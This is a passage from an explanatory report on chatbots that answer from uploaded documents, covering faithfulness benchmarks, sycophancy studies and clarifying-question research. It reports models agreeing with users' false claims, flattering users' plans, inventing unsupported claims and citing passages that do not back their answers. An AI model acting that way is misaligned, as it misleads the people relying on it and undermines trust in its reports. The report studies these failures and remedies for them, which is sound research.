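A long conversation can have a similar effect even if the documents stay the same. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, gave a clinical retrieval system the same query 100 times at each of several conversation lengths. The system hallucinated in 5% of runs with no earlier conversation and in 40% after ten exchanges. The size of this increase may not generalize, since it comes from one system and one query. Still, it suggests that the curator should ask important factual questions in a new chat, unless the answer depends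 on something mentioned only in the old one.

### Scores for the main commercial models

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding, the best-known test of faithfulness to documents, with 1,719 examples. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which keeps the examples but uses newer models as judges.

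A response passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. Vague answers that avoid the request also fail. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that 30% of a model's claims are made up. The table compares these scores with the same models' results on a separate test of facts recalled from training.

| Model | Faithful to the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
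| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Better recall did not make these models more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower with documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, matched Gemini 3 Pro's score with documents but recalled less than half as much. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, so the newest model would not always have been the curator's most faithful option. These results are from December 2025, and all three companies have released newer models since.

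The judges also make a lot of mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the published figures imply that people accepted about 252 as fully supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 245 and GPT-5 about 205. People had accepted more than half of the responses that each judge rejected. A judge that accepted everything would have caught no errors, yet it would have agreed with people about 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5. The leaderboard's scores are therefore probably too low, and small differences between models are not reliable. Scores on the second version are lower than the first version's top score of 83.6%, but the two versions used different judges, so the drop does not show that models have become worse.

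Other tests give very different numbers. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs FaithJudge, in which the judging model sees examples of hallucinations that people have marked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge's tasks as summarising, answering questions and turning data into text. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates for selected models ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%. These models are now old. Vectara's main leaderboard, a separate test, counts only the articles that a model summarises, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult ones. FACTS Grounding would count an evasive answer as a failure.

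More recent models can also give good answers without relying on the documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions, giving them retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant. Both scored higher on the competition's official leaderboard than the research team's own system, which checked and corrected its citations. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 out of 1 for whether its cited passages supported its claims, compared with 0.758 for the team's system. The researchers concluded that the two models had answered mainly from what they learned in training.

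The support scores come from RAGAs, an automatic measure. Roig cites a test in which RAGAs scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.55, so the exact figures are doubtful. The behaviour would still be a problem for the curator, because knowledge from training may be enough to answer a scientific question but cannot supply the terms of a private loan. A citation that does not support the claim also makes the mistake harder to notice.

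### Legal research tools

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal sources before answering. Some marketing had promised "hallucination-free" results, but the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often without such a search.

Thomson Reuters has since published results for newer models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's own model, also called Thomson, with its rivals on many tests, including a group on processing and retrieving from legal documents. Thomson scored highest in that group with 79.7%, followed by Kimi K3 with 79.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 with 78.9% and GPT-5.4 with 78.6%. The company has an interest in its own model doing well, and the leading scores are too close for their order to matter much.

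Thomson Reuters built its model by further training Qwen3.5, an open model, on professional material. The extra training raised the legal document score from 74.1% to 79.7%, while a combined factuality score that includes FACTS Grounding fell from 76.2% to 73.7%. The drop is small, but it fits Roig's results, in which models that used documents better did not always invent less.

These results don't show whether legal tools hallucinate less than they did in 2024. The Stanford team counted false and unsupported answers from finished products, while Chen and colleagues measured how well models alone perform a range of tasks. A model could score 79% because it left out about a fifth of what a lawyer needs or because it made up about a fifth, and making things up would be much more dangerous.

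## Whether documents make a model less likely to agree with a mistaken user

A chatbot with no project sources has little reason to object when the curator mentions a six-month loan, because the curator's statement is its only evidence. If the loan agreement is in its context window, it also has the 90-day clause as evidence. Documents could therefore reduce factual sycophancy by giving the model grounds for disagreeing.

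Without a document to check against, models often agree with a mistaken user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which users simply stated a wrong opinion. Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average. A document can change this only if the model receives the right passage and gives it more weight than the user's claim.

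### How much a user's claim should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far new evidence should change an answer. In its odds form, it multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence. Suppose the loan lasts either 90 days or six months, and both are equally likely at first. The contract passage favours 90 days by 99 to 1. The curator is usually right about loans, so their claim favours six months by 3 to 1.

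odds of 90 days = 1/1 × 99/1 × 1/3 = 33/1

Odds of 33 to 1 are a probability of 33/34, or about 97%, so the model should answer "90 days" and point out the conflict. Agreeing with the curator would be sycophantic. Without the contract in its context window, the odds would be 1 to 3, and the model would be right to lean towards the curator's answer of six months.

A model would have to treat the curator's claim as evidence stronger than 99 to 1 to prefer six months despite the contract. *A Rational Analysis* reports that Atwell and colleagues define sycophancy similarly, as moving further towards a user's belief than Bayes' rule allows.

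Multiplying the odds works only if each piece of evidence adds new information, which a curator repeating the same claim does not do. If a model counted every repetition as new evidence of 3 to 1, five statements would favour six months by 243 to 1 and outweigh the contract.

A user's claim should count for more when the user knows something that the files do not show. Suppose the curator says that the lender signed an amendment last week. The uploaded agreement would contain the 90-day clause with or without an amendment, so the clause is now weak evidence about the current term. If its strength as evidence falls from 99:1 to about 1:1, the odds favour six months by 3:1. The model should plan for six months, but also ask the curator to upload the amendment.

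These numbers are invented, and exact ones are rarely available in real conversations. Models may not calculate anything like this, but the rule is useful for judging whether a change of answer was justified.

### When a user and a source disagree

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) tested how four commercial models weigh claims from different sources. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The team took questions that a model had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and asked them again with one added sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make that option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model had rated most plausible.

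The added sentence attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer. Models followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than the friend. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

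The team then had the user and a credible source each endorse a different wrong answer, and also swapped the two answers in case one was more tempting. When models abandoned their own correct answer, they mostly chose the source's answer over the user's, often by a large margin. This supports using documents, since models do not automatically adopt the user's belief. But because both answers were wrong, the test could not show whether a source helps a model reach the right one.

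Lookup results were especially persuasive. On most models, a user's report that a tool had returned the answer was nearly as persuasive as the tool's own result. So if a curator misremembers the agreement and writes "I checked the agreement and it's six months," a model might give that claim much of the weight it would give the agreement itself. The experiment did not include a real document that contradicted the user's report, as the 90-day clause would contradict the curator's.

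Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agreed in order to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood who would see their answers. The researchers conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer in light of new text. The model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight. Human ratings could still be a cause, since a habit learned from them could persist when the user won't see the answer.

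*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and broader comparison, also found that documents usually have more influence than users. The researchers tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense and arithmetic questions, attributing the same short statements to a user or a document. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. On average, Llama models relied more on users before the later stages of training and more on documents afterwards.

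This preference almost disappeared when the statements were written to fit each question instead of following a fixed template. A user then had 97% to 99% as much influence as a document, compared with about 85% with the template statements. A curator who gives a detailed, plausible explanation for the six-month term may therefore be as persuasive as a document. However, these are older models, and a one-line statement labelled as a document has none of the detail of a signed contract.

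### The same passages with and without an insisting user

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a closer test of the curator's situation in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They collected questions that each of four open-weight models had answered wrongly from memory, then asked them again with up to 3,000 words of real passages, changing only the conversation around the passages. In one condition, a user said they were certain of the model's earlier wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

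When the user insisted, accuracy was 75 points higher with passages that contained the answer than with passages on the same topic that did not. That figure reflects more than resistance to the user, because the models did not know the answers beforehand and needed the passages to find them. The effect of insistence is clearer when the passages stay the same:

| Model | Correct with the answer in the passages | Correct with the same passages and an insisting user |
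|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 73.2% | 40.3% |

The user's wrong claim barely affected Gemma and Qwen3.5, and Qwen3.5's small drop could be due to chance. Nemotron repeated the wrong answer 49% of the time, even though the correct one was in its context window. gpt-oss rarely agreed with the user, but it abstained in 8.3% of cases, up from 0.4% without the claim. If the curator's chatbot abstained, it wouldn't confirm the six-month loan, but it wouldn't give the 90-day term either.

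Text on the right topic gave much less protection than text with the answer. In another condition, the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant. When models then gave a definite answer, they repeated the error 95% of the time with no documents, 82% with passages on the topic, 53% with relevant passages that lacked the answer, and about 9% with passages that contained it. Uploading an agreement therefore does little good if the retrieved text includes the return address but not the loan term.

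The insisting user's message differed from the assistant's in speaker and wording, and it asked for confirmation, so some abstentions may have been refusals to confirm. The wrong answers also came from the models themselves, which may have accepted them more readily than they would a curator's mistake about a private contract. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the right passage can make a model less likely to agree with a mistaken user, and that the size of this effect varies widely between models.

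### When the document is wrong

A model that gives documents more weight than users is also easier to mislead with a bad document. Li and colleagues found that, on questions models had answered correctly without help, the models kept the correct answer an average of 41% of the time when a user contradicted it, but only 31% of the time when a document did. They accepted corrections from documents slightly more often than from users (90% versus 87%).

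Most of the models accepted outside claims without distinguishing well between right and wrong ones. Telling Qwen3-8B to answer only from a document made it rely on the document more but left it less able to resist wrong information. This is a drawback of telling a chatbot to rely on the files, although the same instruction helps when the files are right.

If the curator's six-month error is also in the exhibition brief, the model receives it as a project source, even though it came from the person now asking about the loan. A model should not count the brief and the curator's message as independent evidence. To avoid this, it would need the brief's provenance and would need to give the signed agreement priority on the loan's terms.

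### The cost of making a model harder to persuade

Making models less likely to change their answers would protect the curator from false agreement, but it could also make them ignore good corrections. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this when they compared two Claude models. The figures below show how often each model adopted a suggested answer that differed from its own.

| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a credible source |
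|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

These are not rates of sycophancy, because in half the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 adopted wrong suggestions much less often than Sonnet 5, but it also adopted correct ones much less often.

Opus 5 may simply have been less likely to change its answers in general. To allow for this, the team also compared each model before and after applying methods for reducing sycophancy, including anti-sycophancy instructions and, for two small open models, direct changes to the models' internal activity. When a method made a model less likely to adopt the user's answer, it usually made the model less likely to adopt the credible source's answer too. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

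The team then looked for a shared mechanism inside the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight w, one of the numbers that training sets, they estimated how much removing it would discourage those replies:

pruning score = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which rises as a reply becomes less likely, and ∂ℓ/∂w is how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes. A high score means setting the weight to zero should make sycophantic replies less likely. Each model has billions of weights. The team protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

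On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, pruning lowered Llama's sycophancy rate from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Pruning had little effect on most other abilities, such as reading comprehension and coding.

But the pruned models were also less responsive to credible sources, including sources that would have corrected a mistake. The team measured a claim's influence by how far it changed the log-odds of the suggested answer. In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of correct claims from reliable sources by 53%, but that of wrong claims from users by only 35%. The balance was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 25% and 42%.

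The mechanisms behind sycophancy and updating on reliable sources overlap only in part. When the team selected weights using examples of reliable sources instead of users, 39% of Llama's selected weights and 30% of Qwen's matched those selected for sycophancy. New examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while examples of factual recall gave about 1%. Since many of the weights differ, it may be possible to reduce sycophancy with less damage to useful updating.

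Li and colleagues improved the balance between rejecting wrong claims and accepting correct ones by training Qwen3-8B on examples that combined right and wrong claims from users and documents. The model kept its correct answers against wrong claims 67% of the time, up from 18%, and its accuracy when user and document disagreed rose from 60% to 74%. But its rate of accepting correct claims fell from 92% to 65%, so the trade-off remained.

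This trade-off may matter less for the loan agreement than for general knowledge, because a model has no learned answer about a private loan to stick to, whereas MMLU-Pro tests subjects covered in its training. Shapira and colleagues also used one-line attributions and told models to return only the letter of an answer, so their results do not show how a 20-page contract would affect a model's answers, or how its behaviour would change over weeks of conversation.

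### When a false premise steers the search

The wording of a question can affect which passages the system retrieves. When the model runs its own searches, the curator's mistake can also affect what the model looks for and which results it opens.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, followed this process from first search to final answer. They wrote sets of short documents about fictional people and events, with equal numbers supporting a right and a wrong answer. In one condition, a user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. The table shows how many percentage points three measures fell compared with the same question without a suggestion.

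| Model | Correct answers | Searches that found contrary evidence | Contrary evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No detected fall | No detected fall | No detected fall |
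| Claude Sonnet 5 | No detected fall | No detected fall | No detected fall |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the contrary documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but often did not open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened them almost as often as before but still made more mistakes.

Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' test, where it had nothing to consult. When it could search documents, a wrong suggestion did not detectably reduce its accuracy. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a model that readily follows a user may still correct that user when it can look up the answer.

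The search method probably explains part of Luna and Sol's failure. Xiao and Yu used a keyword search, so a query containing the suggested name brought up documents with that name. Pagadala and colleagues tested two other models that searched about 100,000 documents by meaning. A tentative wrong guess had no measurable effect on which pages those models found, but it did make them more likely to give the wrong answer.

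The order of results can also mislead a model. In a separate test without any suggestion from the user, Xiao and Yu moved a document supporting the wrong answer from second place to first. Nine of ten models then gave the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When models received all the evidence in full, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them. This favours putting the whole agreement in the context window when it fits, although the two versions differed in more than the order of the documents.

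A false premise can be harder to notice when the user builds it into a question. A user who asks "What should we arrange for the fifth month of the loan?" assumes a six-month term without asking the model to check it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such questions in February 2026 by changing one detail in questions about recent BBC stories and putting 100 altered questions to each of four chatbots with web search. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, and its tempting wrong answer option described the nine people who had died.

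Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false detail in 20% of the questions and GPT-5 in 64%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed it out in 78% of cases and Grok 4 in 59%. The four models answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered questions ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4.

Detecting the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude detected it more often than Grok but answered only 46% of the altered questions correctly. The paper sometimes describes a correct answer as finding the true facts and sometimes as choosing "insufficient information", so the detection rates are easier to interpret.

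Suzgun and colleagues describe the failure as sycophancy at the level of retrieval, in which a chatbot accepts the user's version of events and then looks for information that fits it. This is plausible, but they scored the chatbots' reasoning and answers, not their search queries, so a chatbot could instead have found the right article and misread it. Xiao and Yu's experiment gives better evidence that a user's mistake can change the search.

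### Searching for counter-evidence

One remedy is to search for evidence against an answer before giving it to the user. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) adds this step to a retrieval system. The system first retrieves passages in the usual way and drafts an answer. It then writes new queries to find evidence against the draft. A second model estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft, and the system revises its answer if any of these probabilities is at least 0.5.

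If the first search found only the mistaken sentence in the exhibition brief, a second search for a shorter loan period or an earlier return date could still find the 90-day clause.

Ravishankara tested the method on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out common misconceptions. The method answered 79.8% correctly with one collection of documents and 80.1% with another that contained more counter-evidence. Two rival methods, which check whether retrieved text is relevant and supports the answer, scored between 71.1% and 73.9%. The counter-evidence step led the method to reject its first draft on 24.5% of questions with the first collection and 29.3% with the second.

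With the second collection, the new system corrected 124 answers that one rival system had got wrong, but got 60 wrong that the rival had answered correctly. The method could cause similar errors in the museum project because a single contradictory passage is enough to trigger a revision. For example, the system could change a correct answer based on a signed 120-day contract because it found an outdated 90-day draft.

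The test used GPT-4o, a much older model, to both write and judge the answers. It did not include ordinary retrieval without checking, so it does not show how much the method improves on the simplest system. Common misconceptions also have many published refutations, while the correct term of a private loan may appear in only one clause.

A simpler version is to tell the model to look for evidence against its current answer. Xiao and Yu added this instruction after a user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, and also rose for the two GPT-5.6 models. But MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened contrary documents more often. The instruction is worth trying, especially when a model tends to miss contrary evidence, but a model that finds such evidence may still not use it well.

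### Why documents help less with praise and approval

Documents give a model much weaker grounds for resisting social sycophancy than for correcting factual errors. The loan agreement specifies how long the museum may keep the painting, but not whether the exhibition plan is good. If the curator asks for an opinion on a dull plan, the chatbot can praise it without contradicting any of the files.

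Documents can still correct factual claims within an opinion. The budget might show that the curator's plan costs too much, and a visitor survey might show that a similar exhibition attracted few people. But the model would have to decide how much those facts matter and whether to mention them to the curator. An exhibition brief full of the curator's enthusiasm could even make approval seem better supported than it is.

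Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment gives some indirect evidence that social sycophancy works differently from factual sycophancy. Removing the weights that made models give in on factual questions had little effect on their approval of users' conduct and views. On a set of open-ended personal questions, the average social sycophancy score fell only from 93.7% to 92.7% in Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% in Qwen. The models also did not consistently become less positive when commenting on users' work.

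That experiment did not involve uploaded documents, and both models were small. But if social sycophancy does not depend on how a model weighs factual claims, giving the model better facts will not be enough to prevent it. The curator would probably get more useful criticism by supplying a standard to judge the plan against, such as a funder's selection criteria, and asking where the plan falls short.

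## Telling the model to ask questions and to doubt the user's claims

The curator's standing instructions already tell the chatbot to ask when a request is unclear, which should make it find out what the curator means before it starts work. The curator could add an instruction such as "Don't just agree with me," which should make the chatbot check whether the curator is right. Neither instruction is guaranteed to work, and the chatbot can overdo both.

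### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question costs the user a little time and may save a lot. The model should ask when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

In the curator's request for a work plan leading up to "the deadline", the deadline could be the printing of the catalogue or the return of the painting. Suppose both are equally likely, a plan for the wrong date wastes an hour, and answering a question takes a minute. The expected loss from guessing is 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes, so the model should ask. If the conversation had already made one date 99% likely, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, and the model should write the plan and state its assumption. With these figures, asking saves time when the chance of guessing wrong is above 1 in 60.

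Stating the assumption also reduces the time lost to a wrong guess. If the plan opens with "This leads up to the return of the painting", the curator might catch a mistake after five minutes instead of an hour. If asking takes one minute, the model could then guess whenever its chance of error was below 1 in 5. With two equally likely dates, it should still ask, because guessing would lose an average of 2.5 minutes (0.5 × 5).

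The rule depends on the model's estimate of its own chance of error. A model that is wrongly 99% sure which deadline the curator means will apply the rule correctly and not ask.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which had more than one reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they answered it, with or without passages from Wikipedia. The table shows five of the models.

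| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions, no passages | Same, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

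(The paper's text gives the Claude models as version 3.5, but one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

The ten models were worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. On average, they judged 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B could barely tell the two apart. Even when the models judged a question ambiguous, they almost never asked for clarification. Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, and slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

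When given passages, eight models asked questions less often and two asked at the same rate. The average rate fell from 1.2% to 0.4%, or from roughly 70 to 25 of 5,750 answers, and three models accounted for most of the drop. The pattern is consistent, but it rests on a few dozen answers.

Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. The passages did raise average accuracy, from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. Some of the clarifying questions that models stopped asking were also unnecessary. With passages, Haiku almost never asked for clarification when the question was already clear.

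The curator's files could have the same effect, because they contain more than one date that "the deadline" could refer to and don't show which one the curator means. Retrieval might select only the clause about returning the painting, and then the model would see no ambiguity. If the exhibition brief calls one date "the project deadline", the model is right not to ask.

The experiment measured what models do by default, since the prompt asked them to answer. It did not test whether a standing instruction to ask questions would change that.

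### How often newer models ask

In tests run in May 2026, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026, *Wrong with Confidence*) found that models asked questions much more often. They took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. The models had no documents and were told only to answer accurately and concisely.

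The models answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the full questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. A phrase such as "I think" appeared in 27% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of the wrong answers to complete ones, so readers got little warning from the wording.

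These models are newer than most of Su and Cardie's, but the questions were also different. A question about "this chief" that never identifies the chief is obviously missing information, while "Who played Annie?" looks complete. When the project contains files, the curator's mention of a "deadline" is more like the Annie question.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested agents that search for sources and write long, cited reports, which is closer to project work. To learn what people omit from their queries, the team studied 176 cases in which three junior researchers had added information to a first query after an unsatisfactory answer. The first query lacked the scope in 45% of cases, a precise term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions.

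When all of these details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, depending on the set of questions, and showed no sign of noticing the omission in 55% to 74%. Two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 2% of cases. As in the other two studies, the instructions did not mention that a question might be incomplete.

Citations were not detectably less accurate with the vaguer questions. GPT-5.4's cited sources supported its claims 71% of the time with full questions and 69% with vague ones. But on one set of questions, its score for covering what the user wanted to know fell from 0.61 to 0.22. In an example from DR Tulu, the vague version of a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy left out the operation, and much of the answer was about patients coughing up blood.

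A work plan for the wrong deadline could fail in the same way. Every date in it might match the loan agreement, so checking the plan against the files would not reveal the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also found that, in three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that ignored the missing information. This suggests that stating an assumption is a poor substitute for asking a question when a lot is missing. The agents may have noticed only the largest gaps, though, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

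### Asking too much and too little

Models ask questions far more often when they have an easy way to do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing information. On 100 tasks that involved working with other software, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%.

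Asking questions helped all five models on these tasks. The share of tasks that GPT-5.2 completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 42% to 74%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 44% to 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained 32 percentage points, but its gain per question was more than twice GPT-5.2's. A judging model classed GPT-5.2 as asking too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, and Gemini 3 Flash as asking too little in 31%. On software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2's completion rate was 22 percentage points higher with the tool than without it.

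Pu and colleagues also observed that vague references such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make them notice that something was missing. "The deadline" is also a vague reference. A curator who wrote "make a work plan" without mentioning a deadline might be more likely to get a question back.

The team then added different instructions about the user's availability and counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions over 300 runs. The last column shows how much the share of completed intermediate steps rose when the model could ask questions.

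| Added instruction | Questions | Gain in steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is available; ask if necessary information is missing | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

Instructions changed how often this model asked questions, but the returns fell quickly. The model asked 62 more questions in the second row than in the first and gained 6.6 points, while the 80 further questions in the last row added only 2.3. An unqualified instruction to "ask clarifying questions" may therefore add many questions of little value.

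Giving the model the decision rule instead should help. The curator could write: "If my request has two readings that would lead to different work, ask me which I mean. Otherwise, state your assumption in the first line and continue." This makes the model judge the request before answering it, which the models in Su and Cardie's study could do to some extent but rarely did unprompted. Limiting questions to readings that would lead to different work should also filter out some false alarms. This wording is untested. Pu and colleagues' tasks always had something missing, so their results do not show how often a model would interrupt the curator over a clear request.

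### Training a model to ask at the right time

Developers can go further and train a model on the consequences of asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, did this by pausing a task at a given point and running it forward several times in two ways. In some runs the model first asked a particular question, and in others it simply carried on. The estimated value of the question is the difference between the average results:

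value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A second, smaller model learns to predict this value, and the system asks only if the prediction is above zero. In the example of the curator's two deadlines, asking loses 1 minute and carrying on loses 30 on average, so the value is −1 − (−30) = 29 minutes and the system asks. If the chance of error is 1%, the value is −1 − (−0.6) = −0.4 minutes, so the system doesn't ask. This is the same decision rule as before, but it uses measured results instead of guessed probabilities.

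The method also discourages questions that would reveal something about the user but not help with the task. In the paper's example, a travel assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline, so it would help to ask when the user needs to arrive, but not which airline they prefer.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared it with 13 alternatives. The table gives the best result from each group on three tests.

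| Method | Travel planning tasks | Correctly judging whether to ask | Answers to questions with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Prompting | 29.3% | 71.6% | 45.0% |
| Asking above a set level of uncertainty or expected benefit | 49.2% | 73.1% | 45.0% |
| Other training methods | 50.5% | 77.5% | 46.3% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

Prompting helped a little and training helped more, especially in travel planning. But the prompts were general methods for step-by-step reasoning or self-review, and none directly told the model to ask questions. All the users were simulated, and larger models may follow instructions better than this one. Even the trained model obtained every missing detail in only 35% of the tasks in the last column. The curator cannot retrain a commercial chatbot, so this research matters mainly for what future products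 may do by default.

Asking the curator to clarify would not correct the error about the six-month loan, because the claim is clear but wrong. This error calls for the second kind of instruction, which tells the model to doubt the user's claims.

### Turning a claim into a question

The form of the user's own message has a large effect on how readily a model agrees. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten claims:

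- two plain statements, one for and one against
- four beliefs, for and against, starting "I believe" or "The user believes"
- four convictions, for and against, starting "I am convinced" or "The user is convinced"

Including the original question, each topic has 11 versions, for 440 prompts in all. The researchers used a factorial design, varying several features in combination to separate the effect of each. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. Two judging models scored every answer from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and three related faults.

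Questions drew almost no sycophancy. The paper's estimates imply that the odds of a higher sycophancy score were about 34 times as great for a claim as for a question. Among claims, the odds were about 2.4 times as great for a belief ("I believe") as for a plain statement, but only 1.1 times as great for a conviction as for a belief. First-person wording raised the odds by about a quarter compared with wording about "the user".

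The practical size of the effect is harder to judge. The paper reports a gap of 24 percentage points between claims and questions, which would be 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. But the median score across conditions was only 1, so most answers showed little sycophancy.

Dubois and colleagues then tested remedies. In one, the model rephrased the user's claim as a question and then answered the question. In another, a separate model rephrased the claim, and the answering model received only the question. They compared both with a plain instruction to respond "without being sycophantic".

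| Remedy | Fall in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 46% |
| The same model rewrites the claim, then answers | 62% |
| A separate model rewrites the claim | 81% |

The plain instruction helped, but both kinds of rewriting helped more. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less, lowering the odds by about 21%, compared with 50% for the plain instruction on the same kind of prompt.

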